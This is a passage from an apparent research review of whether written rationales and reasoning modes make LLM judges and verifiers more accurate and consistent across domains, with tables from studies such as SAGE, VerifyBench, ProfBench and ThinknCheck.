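| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
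|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% → 12.9% | 38.8% → 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% → 19.1% | 41.5% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

Without the rationale, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set only seven did, and some of the other six became much more consistent. The researchers also had each judge score answers one at a time, and counted how often the higher-scoring answer was the one it preferred in a direct comparison. Without rationales, this agreement fell for nine judges on the easy set but rose for nine on the hard set.

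The SAGE researchers attribute the split on the hard set to ability. They argue that weak judges need the written comparison and strong ones don't. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that small models chose better between two answers after writing a rationale, but it fits SAGE's results only loosely. GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent judge on the hard set, but improved without a rationale. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also changed little on the hard set, but both are trained to reason before they answer, so the verdict-only prompt may have removed only the text they write after that reasoning.

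Consistency is also a flawed measure of judgment, because a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both SAGE measures. If judges declare more ties when they can't write, their consistency could rise on the hard set without any improvement in judgment. Across the 13 judges, instability correlates strongly (0.89) with the error rate on the human-labelled benchmark RewardBench 2. That supports using SAGE to compare models, but it doesn't show that a prompt change that lowers a model's instability also makes it more accurate.

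SAGE sorts its questions into five categories (factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety and focus), so its tables also allow a rough estimate of how much each judge's instability varies by category. On both the easy and hard sets, the gap in instability between the best and worst category was wider without the rationale for 10 of the 13 judges. The average gap grew from about 8 to 10 points on the easy set and from about 20 to 23 on the hard one. This is modest evidence that rationales make a judge's consistency more even across kinds of task.

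In mathematics, though, 12 of the 13 judges were less consistent without a rationale on the easy set, while nine were more consistent without one on the hard set. Ties could explain the reversal. If one strong model wrote all six solutions and most are right, "tie" is often the correct verdict, and a judge that has to write a comparison may find differences that don't matter. When some solutions are wrong, writing the comparison helps the judge find the errors.

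The researchers also had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers, which reduced instability by 16.1%. They conclude that without a fixed rubric, judges shift their criteria from pair to pair. Writing a new rationale for each comparison still allows these shifts.

### Free-form and structured reasoning in mathematics grading

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) compares free and constrained reasoning more directly, using solutions to competition mathematics problems from two benchmarks with human grades, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Free-form reasoning often made the judges less consistent and didn't significantly change their performance. Reasoning within a prescribed structure restored the lost consistency, and often brought the grades closer to the human ones than a single pass without reasoning did. The pattern was strongest for models trained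 to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

A model like DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, so the structure probably helped by directing that reasoning rather than by giving the model a chance to reason. That would agree with Wang and Reid's finding that checking, but not restatement, distinguished the longer solutions that succeeded from those that failed. A structured prompt therefore changes two things at once, since it requires reasons and also specifies what the judge should look for.

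What the judge looked for seems to have mattered most. The most reliable strategy in the study was a single prompt to compare the student's solution with a reference answer. It ranked in the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models, and ranked first on three. More elaborate pipelines, including debates between models, did worse. RAND reports a similar result from a study of automated grading, where one prompt with a single rubric did better than splitting the criteria into separate judgments.

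The best prompt may also depend on the problem. *Mixture of Graders* (2026) tests 13 strategies on the same two benchmarks and finds that none is consistently best. In hindsight, the best strategy for a problem differed from the best overall strategy 76% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the figure would be about 92% if all 13 strategies were equally good and the grades were noisy. The researchers provide better evidence by training a small model to choose a strategy from only the problem and its reference answer. The model reduced the mean squared error of the grades by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy, so some of the variation between problems must be predictable.

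### Eight tokens or four thousand

Limiting a judge's output length looks like a cleaner intervention than giving it an instruction. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used limits of 8 and about 4,000 tokens. Each verifier received a university-level or competition question in mathematics, physics, chemistry or biology, a reference answer, and a long solution written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. It had to decide whether the solution agreed with the reference answer, and experts supplied the true labels.

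The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale, because no model has results both with and without one. According to Li and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 models and the specially trained xVerify models output only a verdict, so a higher token limit doesn't lengthen their output. The models that write out their reasoning, such as Qwen3, produced no valid verdict within 8 tokens.

The domain spread in accuracy, calculated from the tables for complete solutions, behaves accordingly.

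| Verifier | Worst and best subject, 8 tokens | Spread | Worst and best subject, 4,000 tokens | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C | 83.0%, 96.3% | 13.3 points | 82.8%, 96.2% | 13.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7%, 89.5% | 20.8 points | 54.6%, 89.5% | 34.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.6%, 91.3% | 36.7 points | 62.3%, 91.7% | 29.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.5%, 95.4% | 33.9 points | 62.3%, 95.4% | 33.1 points |
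| Qwen3-14B | no valid verdicts | – | 84.3%, 97.0% | 12.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | no valid verdicts | – | 74.7%, 95.9% | 21.2 points |

The xVerify spread stays the same, as expected if the model's output doesn't change. Some Qwen2.5 spreads widen and others narrow, almost entirely because of biology. In the other three subjects, no Qwen2.5 model's accuracy differs by more than 0.4 points between the limits. The biology percentages are consistent with a test set of only 249 items, although the benchmark is meant to have about 1,000 questions per subject.

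The tables give recall but not precision, and the recall figures cannot safely be compared between the two limits. The entire recall rows for the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between the two tables, almost certainly by mistake. Qwen2.5-7B has the same accuracy in physics under both limits, yet its recall is 98.2% under one and 86.6% under the other.

For a single model under a single limit, it is possible to go a little further. Every recall figure is a whole number of accepted answers divided by the number of correct answers in that subject, so the published percentages reveal the base rates, and from these the precision follows. The results for Qwen3-14B, which writes its reasoning, come out like this if its own recall figures are right:

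| Subject | Base rate | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Precision if the base rate were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 85% | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Chemistry | 34% | 93% | 96% | 85% | 91% |
| Biology | 45% | 84% | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Physics | 88% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 88% |

Precision is 18 points higher in physics than in mathematics, almost entirely because their base rates differ. With equal base rates, precision in the two subjects is about equal, and the spread across all four subjects falls from 21 points to 11. High accuracy in physics is also easy to reach, since a verifier that accepted every answer would score 88%, slightly above Qwen2.5-7B's 86.7%.

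### Judges that reason when told not to

An instruction to give just a verdict works as a control only if the model obeys it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how often six models do, using yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They switched off the models' reasoning mode, or set it to its minimum if it couldn't be switched off, and had GPT-5.5 check the visible text for any reasoning steps. GPT-5.5's labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on a sample of 600 outputs. In a stricter condition, the prompt also said, "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

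| Kind of answer | Responses with visible inference, reasoning mode off | With the strict instruction as well |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Most judges answer yes or no, or choose from a short list, so a strict instruction against reasoning should usually work for them. Just leaving out the request for a rationale is riskier. Lei and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions with numerical answers into verification tasks, in which Qwen3-32B had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. With its reasoning mode off but no instruction against reasoning, the model still wrote out its reasoning in 37% of its responses.

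This leakage also varies by subject, which is the more serious problem for a comparison across domains. On multiple-choice questions with reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B showed visible inference in 4% of its responses in the humanities, 11% in the social sciences and 60% in science and mathematics. If it behaved the same way as a judge, its "verdict-only" responses would rarely contain reasoning on history but often would on physics. Adding a rationale would then appear to do little for physics, because much of the reasoning was already there, and this would distort any estimate of how rationales change the spread between domains.

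Stronger controls can themselves lower accuracy. Lei and colleagues also started the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box. In the four models they tested this way, accuracy on yes-or-no questions was about nine points lower than with the strict instruction. The strict instruction had already left almost no visible reasoning, so the unnatural format must have caused most of the loss.

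*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) combines several controls. Its verifiers chose which of two written accounts matched a video, such as one showing an object hidden under shuffled cups. In the main test, two videos had the same beginning and end but different moves in between, and each account was right for one of them. A verifier succeeded only if it got both videos right. Guessing independently on each video would succeed 25% of the time, and giving the same answer for both would always fail.

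| Model | Verdict read from token probabilities | Written answer of at most 8 tokens | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9% | 16% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9% | 8% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Molmo2-8B | 2% | 2% | 25% |

The eight-token condition shows that letting the models write an answer in the ordinary way was not enough. Weng and Huang also interrupted the rationales to see what verdict the models would give at that point. Three of the models stayed below 20% after 64 tokens of reasoning and reached 62% to 84% after 256, so the gain depended on the reasoning text.

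When Weng and Huang asked InternVL for a concise answer, it still wrote about 3,100 tokens and succeeded 95% of the time. Without any reasoning, it succeeded 5% of the time. Using the concise prompt as the no-rationale condition would therefore have reversed the result for this model, making it appear that asking for a rationale lowered its success rate by 25 points.

The benefit didn't carry over to natural video. Reasoning helped with the cup videos because they show every move, so the verifier only has to work out where the moves lead. In 400 natural clips, it first had to find the relevant event, and asking for a rationale produced no significant gain for any model. On pairs where the wrong account was that the event never happened, asking for a rationale instead of a short written answer lowered accuracy by 19 points for Qwen and 23 for InternVL, while GLM and Molmo improved slightly.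 Reasoning hurt when the model had missed the event. In a separate analysis of Qwen's rationales for these pairs, Qwen concluded that the event never occurred in 396 of its 440 wrong verdicts.

### The instruction and the text it produces

Comparing two prompts on the same model and items removes differences in model ability and item difficulty, leaving the effect of one instruction on one model. That effect has two parts, because the new wording can change the verdict the judge would give before it writes anything, and the rationale can then change it again.

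On the natural clips with a denied event, Weng and Huang could separate the effect of asking for a rationale from the effect of writing one, and the models differed. Under the rationale prompt, InternVL's accuracy was 80% just before it began its rationale and 61% after it, so writing the rationale caused the drop. Qwen's accuracy was already 48% before the first word of its rationale, compared with 62% when the prompt asked for a concise answer, so the prompt itself lowered it. A developer could fix InternVL's problem by reading the verdict before the model writes its rationale, but that would not help with Qwen.

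Few researchers can read a verdict at that point, particularly from commercial models. A verdict-first condition like Chiang and Lee's is easier to run, and it can serve as a substitute because the prompt still asks for an explanation. SAGE's ablation has no such condition, so some of the changes in its results may come from the wording of the prompts.

Using several wordings for each condition would also help, since rewording alone changed false positive rates in Kim and colleagues' citation checks by more than many of the effects that researchers attribute to rationales. The SAGE researchers tried other prompts and found that consistency changed little, but they tested only Qwen3-4B. Removing the rationale had also barely affected that model, so it is a poor guide to how the other judges would respond.

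## Experiments that switch a model's reasoning mode on and off

Hybrid models such as Qwen3 can judge with their reasoning mode on or off, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the model or the prompt. This avoids adding an instruction that could itself make the judge stricter or more lenient before it writes anything.

Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason is much less informative than switching reasoning on and off within the same model. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had more than 40 models decide whether professional reports met experts' criteria. They measured agreement with the experts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" verdicts (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall). A version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly scored 75.5, while a separate version of the same size, trained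 to reason, scored 41.5, which is worse than guessing. But three of four judges improved when the researchers switched reasoning on within the same model, so the 41.5 probably reflects something else about that version, perhaps its output format.

Turning reasoning mode on or off still changes more than whether the judge reasons. Developers recommend different sampling settings for the two modes (for Qwen3, a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without). Models also learn to use reasoning mode largely by solving problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics and code, rather than by assessing other models' work. Reasoning mode may therefore help a judge most when the judge can check an answer by solving the problem itself.

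Models differ widely in how much they reason with reasoning mode on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared both modes in five frontier models, average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Lei and colleagues found that even with the mode off, models often go on reasoning in their visible answers.

### Small judges on four kinds of task

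*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao et al., 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each judge picked the better of two answers from RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders. The benchmark has four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). Hard chat includes answers that read well but are wrong or solve a slightly different task, so a judge swayed by style can score below the 50% expected from guessing.

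The table gives accuracy in percent, first with reasoning off and then with it on. The last column is the domain spread calculated from these scores.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 19.5 → 36.4 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 39.9 → 32.9 points |
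| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 35.0 → 17.3 points |

Turning reasoning on raised all twelve scores, but the spread between categories halved for the largest judge (4B) and nearly doubled for the smallest (0.6B). Hard chat was the lowest-scoring category throughout. The 4B judge gained 18.7 points on hard chat, while its chat score was already too high to rise much. The 0.6B judge gained 19 points on chat and 19 on mathematics and code, but stayed close to random guessing on hard chat and safety.

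With reasoning on, the smallest judge also failed to give a verdict in the required format for 4% to 14% of items, depending on the category. If Jayarao and colleagues counted these failures as errors, its valid verdicts were right almost exactly half the time on both hard chat and safety. Its reasoning was apparently worthless in these categories, as one would expect if a rationale helps only when the model can carry out the steps.

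For the 4B judge, they also counted how often each mode was right when the other was wrong. On mathematics and code, only the reasoning mode was right for 16.6% of the verdicts, and only the non-reasoning mode for 1.7%, a ratio of almost ten to one. The ratio was about six to one on hard chat, two to one on safety, and only three to two on ordinary chat, where both modes were right 93% of the time.

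These categories are kinds of task rather than sources of text. Checking a proof takes different skills from choosing the more helpful chat reply, but a verifier does much the same job with an encyclopedia article as with an academic paper. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether reasoning evens out performance between encyclopedic and academic text.

A test in 23 languages comes slightly closer, because the tasks stay the same while the text changes. On a 20% sample of a multilingual version of the benchmark, reasoning raised the 4B judge's average from 75.6% to 84.5%, with gains in every language. The gap between the best and worst language shrank from 9.6 to 7.1 points. Persian, the weakest language without reasoning, gained 13 points. Simplified Chinese gained less than five and became the weakest, as its score on ordinary chat fell from 96% to 85%.

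### Examples, rubrics, references and votes

Jayarao and colleagues also tried four other ways to help the judge, all with the reasoning mode off. They gave it up to seven worked examples, a rubric, or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or took a vote over repeated judgments. The table shows the results for the 4B model. Compute is relative to the plain judge and averaged over the four categories.

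| Setting | Average accuracy | Hard chat | Safety | Spread | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 79.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 35.0 points | 1.0 |
| Repeated votes | 80.0% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 34.4 points | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 83.6% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 24.9 points | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 26.5 points | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 85.3% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 24.8 points | 1.4 |
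| Reasoning mode | 89.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 17.3 points | 1.8 |

Reasoning gave the highest average, the best worst-category score and the smallest spread. Voting barely helped, which suggests that the plain judge tended to repeat its mistakes. The reference answer did well for the compute it used, but that figure covers only reading the reference, not having a stronger model write it.

Safety is the exception, with the rubric beating reasoning by 7.6 points at 4B and by 12.8 at 1.7B, although it lost at 0.6B (44.0% against 48.1%). Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on policy, which a rubric can spell out. That is plausible, but their rubrics also revealed much of the answer. They wrote a separate one for each subset of the benchmark. The rubric for dangerous requests states that the correct behaviour is to refuse, and the one for harmless requests that merely sound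 dangerous states that a response is required. In practice, a large part of a safety judge's work is deciding which kind of request it has been given. The comparison also has no judge that used both a rubric and the reasoning mode, a combination many developers would want to try.

By the compute estimates, the 4B judge wrote roughly a fifth to a third as many tokens as it read even with reasoning off, far more than a bare verdict needs. Switching reasoning on multiplied the compute used for writing by about four to seven, but total compute by only 1.8, because reading the question and both answers took most of it. The short replies written with reasoning off may contain reasons, so the experiment could understate the advantage of reasoning over a verdict-only judge. The estimates are reliable only for comparing settings within one model, because the table lists the same reading compute for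 all three model sizes, which can't be right.

### Misleading cues

The same researchers also measured how consistent the 4B judge's verdicts were on 1,000 RewardBench items after irrelevant changes. They swapped the order of the answers, or added a sentence to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer or that one assistant volunteered at an animal shelter. For the verbosity test, they had another model pad the worse answer with redundant text. The table gives consistency in percent, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

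| Cue | All categories | Hard chat | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4 → 91.3 | 72.8 → 80.0 | 76.4 → 96.4 |
| Majority opinion | 86.6 → 91.8 | 79.2 → 84.4 | 84.5 → 95.5 |
| Claimed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 → 93.2 | 85.7 → 83.7 | 86.5 → 96.6 |
| Demographic group | 87.8 → 93.2 | 79.3 → 87.9 | 84.0 → 95.6 |
| Irrelevant detail | 89.2 → 93.8 | 84.1 → 89.1 | 84.4 → 96.6 |
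| Padding (two categories only) | 73.9 → 83.5 | 59.5 → 71.9 | 88.3 → 95.1 |

Every average improved, but mathematics and code account for much of the gain. A judge that can work out which solution is correct is less likely to be swayed by the claimed author or the order of the answers, so its consistency rises along with its accuracy. In other domains the gains were smaller, and some scores fell. With a claimed author, consistency fell slightly in both chat categories, and the average excluding mathematics and code dropped from 92.8% to 92.1%. Some of the inconsistency is sampling noise, since both modes ran at temperatures above zero.

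Tests of larger models provide similar evidence. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek decided whether to approve 34 fictional cases after seeing the recorded outcome of an earlier one. That outcome shifted the approval rate by 55 percentage points with reasoning off and by 38 with it on. However, reasoning also cut the approval rate without any precedent from 54% to 25%, which left less room for a past refusal to lower it. In the study of moral judgments, reasoning made verdicts less dependent on people's demographic details in three of the five models and more dependent in none.

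### Judging reports in four professional fields

ProfBench allows a more direct comparison of domains, because the judge's task is the same in all four of its fields (physics, chemistry, finance and consulting). The judge reads a report and one criterion, then answers yes or no. With reasoning off, it could write only a single token, so it gave a verdict with no written rationale. The table gives macro-F1 with reasoning off and then on for the four models tested in both modes.

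| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting | All | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.9 → 87.0 | 67.3 → 68.7 | 70.8 → 71.6 | 79.6 → 81.2 | 76.3 → 78.4 | 15.6 → 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6 → 83.7 | 68.2 → 67.0 | 68.2 → 72.2 | 80.6 → 81.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 | 15.4 → 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.6 → 84.3 | 68.2 → 69.3 | 68.3 → 70.8 | 78.7 → 80.3 | 75.2 → 77.3 | 11.4 → 15.0 |
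| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.0 → 75.7 | 66.9 → 66.3 | 68.1 → 69.9 | 76.3 → 77.8 | 75.2 → 74.0 | 18.1 → 11.5 |

The three judges that improved overall became less even across fields. Claude, the only one that got worse, became more even, but only because its physics score, previously its best, fell by nine points. Choosing the setting with the smaller spread would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lower overall score for all four models.

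Chemistry was almost always the weakest field, and reasoning changed scores there by less than 1.5 points in either direction. No judge in the study scored above 70.2 in chemistry, and even an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answering in one token reached 69.3. Something about the chemistry items seems to limit every judge's score, much as ExpertQA does in LLM-AggreFact. The share of criteria that the reports met may be part of the reason, because macro-F1, like precision, depends on the base rate.

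Reasoning also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more lenient and Claude stricter. Gemini's acceptance rate for criteria was about 6 points below the experts' without reasoning and about 2 points above it with reasoning. Claude's went from about 7 points below the experts' to 10 below. Claude had also become stricter in Tu and colleagues' experiment, after reading another model's reasoning.

The effect of reasoning may depend more on the type of criterion than on the field. ProfBench raised GPT-5's effort setting from minimal to high and found that its score on style criteria rose from 64.8 to 79.1, while its score on information-extraction criteria fell from 78.9 to 78.3. The size of the style gain is uncertain because style criteria make up only 3% of the total, but many of them require tedious checking, such as whether a report rounds every share price to two decimal places. High effort also helped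 GPT-5 in physics (86.8 to 90.2) but not in finance (71.2 to 69.4). ProfBench then built a judge from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that used high effort for physics, chemistry and style and low effort for everything else. This judge scored slightly better than the same model at any single effort setting, but the split was chosen after seeing results on the same items.

### Frontier judges in 2026

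Newer judges might benefit less from reasoning because their immediate verdicts are better, or they might benefit more because their reasoning is better. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent commercial models with reasoning mode on and off. Each judge received an instruction, a response and a list of constraints, such as a word limit, and labelled each constraint as met, partly met or not met. The prompt asked only for the labels.

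To measure stability, the researchers ran each judge five times at a temperature of 1 and counted the constraints whose label changed between runs. In a separate test at a temperature of 0, they rearranged the prompt without changing its content. The table gives all four measures with reasoning off and on.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed over five runs | Changed by rearranged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
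| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% → 80.9% | 59.2 → 61.6 | 9.5% → 14.7% | 9.0% → 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 60.7 → 63.7 | 5.7% → 5.2% | 6.4% → 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 84.8% | 58.5 → 60.3 | 2.9% → 14.1% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5% → 83.6% | 51.8 → 56.9 | 7.4% → 14.8% | 5.6% → 6.7% |

Accuracy is a poor measure because the responses met 555 of the 653 constraints. A judge that labelled every constraint as met would score 85%, better than most of these judges, but its macro-F1 would be only about 31. Reasoning improved macro-F1 for all four judges, which means they got better at detecting failures. However, the gains are small and are based on only 98 constraints that the responses didn't fully meet.

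With reasoning on, every judge except Sonnet gave the same verdict less often across repeated runs, and Haiku's verdicts changed almost five times as often. This can happen because a reasoning judge writes a new rationale on each run, and different rationales can lead to different verdicts. The lower consistency did not mean the judges were less accurate. In most settings, rearranging the prompt corrected errors about as often as it introduced them.

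Gains were larger on a much longer task, which also showed more clearly that averages can mislead. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models review recordings of AI agents using a computer, often over hundreds of steps. For each step, the judge identified the subgoal the agent was pursuing and judged whether the subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The table shows macro-F1 for the two larger models at three of the six effort settings.

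| Judge and effort | Which subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Complete | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 95.8 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 93.3 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 94.9 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 |

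Sol's score on completion rose by 26 points, while its score on feasibility fell by almost 6. Human annotators called 15.3% of the subgoals infeasible. Sol became more optimistic as it reasoned more, calling 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised the mean score for Sol, Terra and the smallest model, Luna, but lowered the score on the worst question and widened the gap between the best and worst questions by about eight points.

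A little reasoning was sometimes worse than none, as in Terra's results. The researchers suspect that a tight limit cuts the reasoning short. This might also explain why every model in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) had a higher F1 with reasoning off than with a small reasoning budget.

Some judging tasks are so easy that extra reasoning adds nothing. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten reasoning models 600 difficult questions, each with the correct answer and another model's answer, and asked whether the other model's answer was right. Accuracy at low reasoning effort was within about 0.1 points of accuracy at the default medium effort, and about 2% of verdicts changed. But the judge only had to compare two answers, and both settings involved some reasoning. The judges also supplied some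 of the labels, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the shared verdict as correct on the 429 items where all 60 judge designs agreed. No setting could be wrong on those items. Among the 47 items on which the judges disagreed most, changing the effort flipped 13.5% of verdicts.

Reasoning also leaves many errors uncorrected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two decision models. When one of the decision models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Setting the LLM judges to high effort didn't change the study's main conclusions. Jev can't write, so the mistakes it shares with judges that reason may come from how they all interpret the criteria, or from the human labels, and longer reasoning is unlikely to fix either.

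None of the on/off experiments covered here varies only the source of the text, but a result from question answering gives some idea of what to expect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on ten practice tests for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning but by only 0.2 on reading comprehension. If judges behave the same way, reasoning should help a verifier less when it only has to find a claim in a document than when it has to combine several passages or follow an argument, whether the document is an encyclopedia article or an academic paper.

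## Verifiers trained to write a rationale

Developers can train a verifier on worked examples of verification, so that it learns what to check and how to reach a verdict from those checks. This can make a small model competitive with much larger ones, but measuring what the rationale itself adds requires comparing the verifier with an equally well-trained verdict-only model.

### Distilling rationales from a larger model

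In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from text that a larger one (the teacher) has written. The developer starts with items whose correct labels are known. The teacher writes a rationale and a verdict for each item, the developer discards the cases where the verdict disagrees with the label, and the student learns to reproduce the rest token by token. For an item x with rationale r and label y, training minimises

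−log p(r, y | x) = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r).

A verdict-only student minimises −log p(y | x), so it has only a token or two to learn from per item.

Discarding rationales that lead to wrong verdicts can leave many flawed ones in the training data. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) points out that a teacher that guesses still gets a yes-or-no verdict right half the time. Suppose that 60 of every 100 rationales are sound and lead to the right verdict, while the other 40 are flawed and lead to it half the time. The developer keeps all 60 sound rationales and 20 flawed ones, so a quarter of the training rationales are flawed.

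The real share of correct solutions with invalid reasoning can be much higher. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had Llama-2 7B answer yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and write out its reasoning. It got 59% right, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those correct solutions.

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained verifiers to choose among such solutions. These verifiers score other models' reasoning without writing their own, so the experiment tests the quality of the training material rather than the effect of writing a rationale. To select better training solutions, the researchers ran a knockout tournament for each question among eight solutions with the right answer. For each pair, the model that had written the solutions voted five times on which had the sounder reasoning. The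 table compares verifiers trained on the winners with verifiers trained on any solution that had the right answer. In the first test, one of five candidate solutions was valid, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Dataset | Picked the valid solution | Picked a correct answer (separate test) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 38.9% → 53.1% | 52.4% → 54.8% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.0% → 40.9% | 45.8% → 46.9% |
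| StrategyQA | 30.1% → 39.0% | 67.1% → 67.3% |

Better training rationales made the verifiers better at recognising sound reasoning but hardly improved the answers they chose. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute the smaller gain on DROP to its arithmetic questions, where flawed reasoning rarely produces the right number. If they are right, checking only the final answer works worst when only two answers are possible, as in most verification. Larger tournaments were counterproductive because the voting model tended to choose longer rationales, and each extra round strengthened that bias.

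Zhang and colleagues also improved their training rationales by giving the teacher a reference solution while it wrote, which made errors easier to find. They left the reference out of the student's training data so that the student would not depend on having one.

### ThinknCheck

ThinknCheck, the small verifier that Rao and colleagues distilled from GPT-4o-mini, is a version of Google's Gemma 3 compressed to four bits per weight. The researchers set aside 20% of the 24,100 filtered items for development. They inspected 100 of the rationales by hand and found them accurate. For comparison, they trained a verdict-only model on the same items, changing only the prompt and the expected output.

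The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that was not in the training data.

| Verifier | Parameters | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, no further training, verdict-only | 1B | 55.7% | – |
| Gemma 3, no further training, prompted to reason | 1B | 51.4% | – |
| Gemma 3, trained verdict-only | 1B | 57.5% | 21.7% |
| ThinknCheck, rationale-first | 1B | 78.1% | 64.7% |
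| AlignScore, verdict-only | 355M | 70.4% | – |
| MiniCheck-7B, verdict-only | 7B | 77.4% | 50.0% |

Prompting the original model to reason brought its performance close to chance, while training it on rationales added more than 22 points. Prompting alone apparently can't get useful reasoning from a model this small, although Rao and colleagues tried only one such prompt.

Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and is rewarded for the right format and the right verdict. After this training, the original model scored 52.6%, and one that had first learned from the rationales scored 74.2%, still below ThinknCheck. The rewarded models tended to accept any claim that reused the document's wording. The run was short, at 400 steps, and used a simple reward, so Rao and colleagues do not draw a general conclusion about the method.

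When ThinknCheck's test outputs were sorted into ten equal groups by rationale length, balanced accuracy followed an inverted U, peaking at medium lengths. Recall exceeded precision for the shortest rationales and fell below it for the longest. By definition, recall exceeds precision exactly when a verifier accepts more claims than are truly supported, so ThinknCheck was too lenient when it wrote little, often because a claim shared words with the document, and too strict when it wrote a lot.

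Rao and colleagues warn that length may not be the cause, since harder claims tend to get longer rationales. The groups may also differ in their mix of datasets and their share of supported claims. Cutting every rationale to a medium length might therefore not improve accuracy. In Wang and Reid's matched comparison of problem solutions, length by itself made almost no difference.

### Whether the rationale explains the gap

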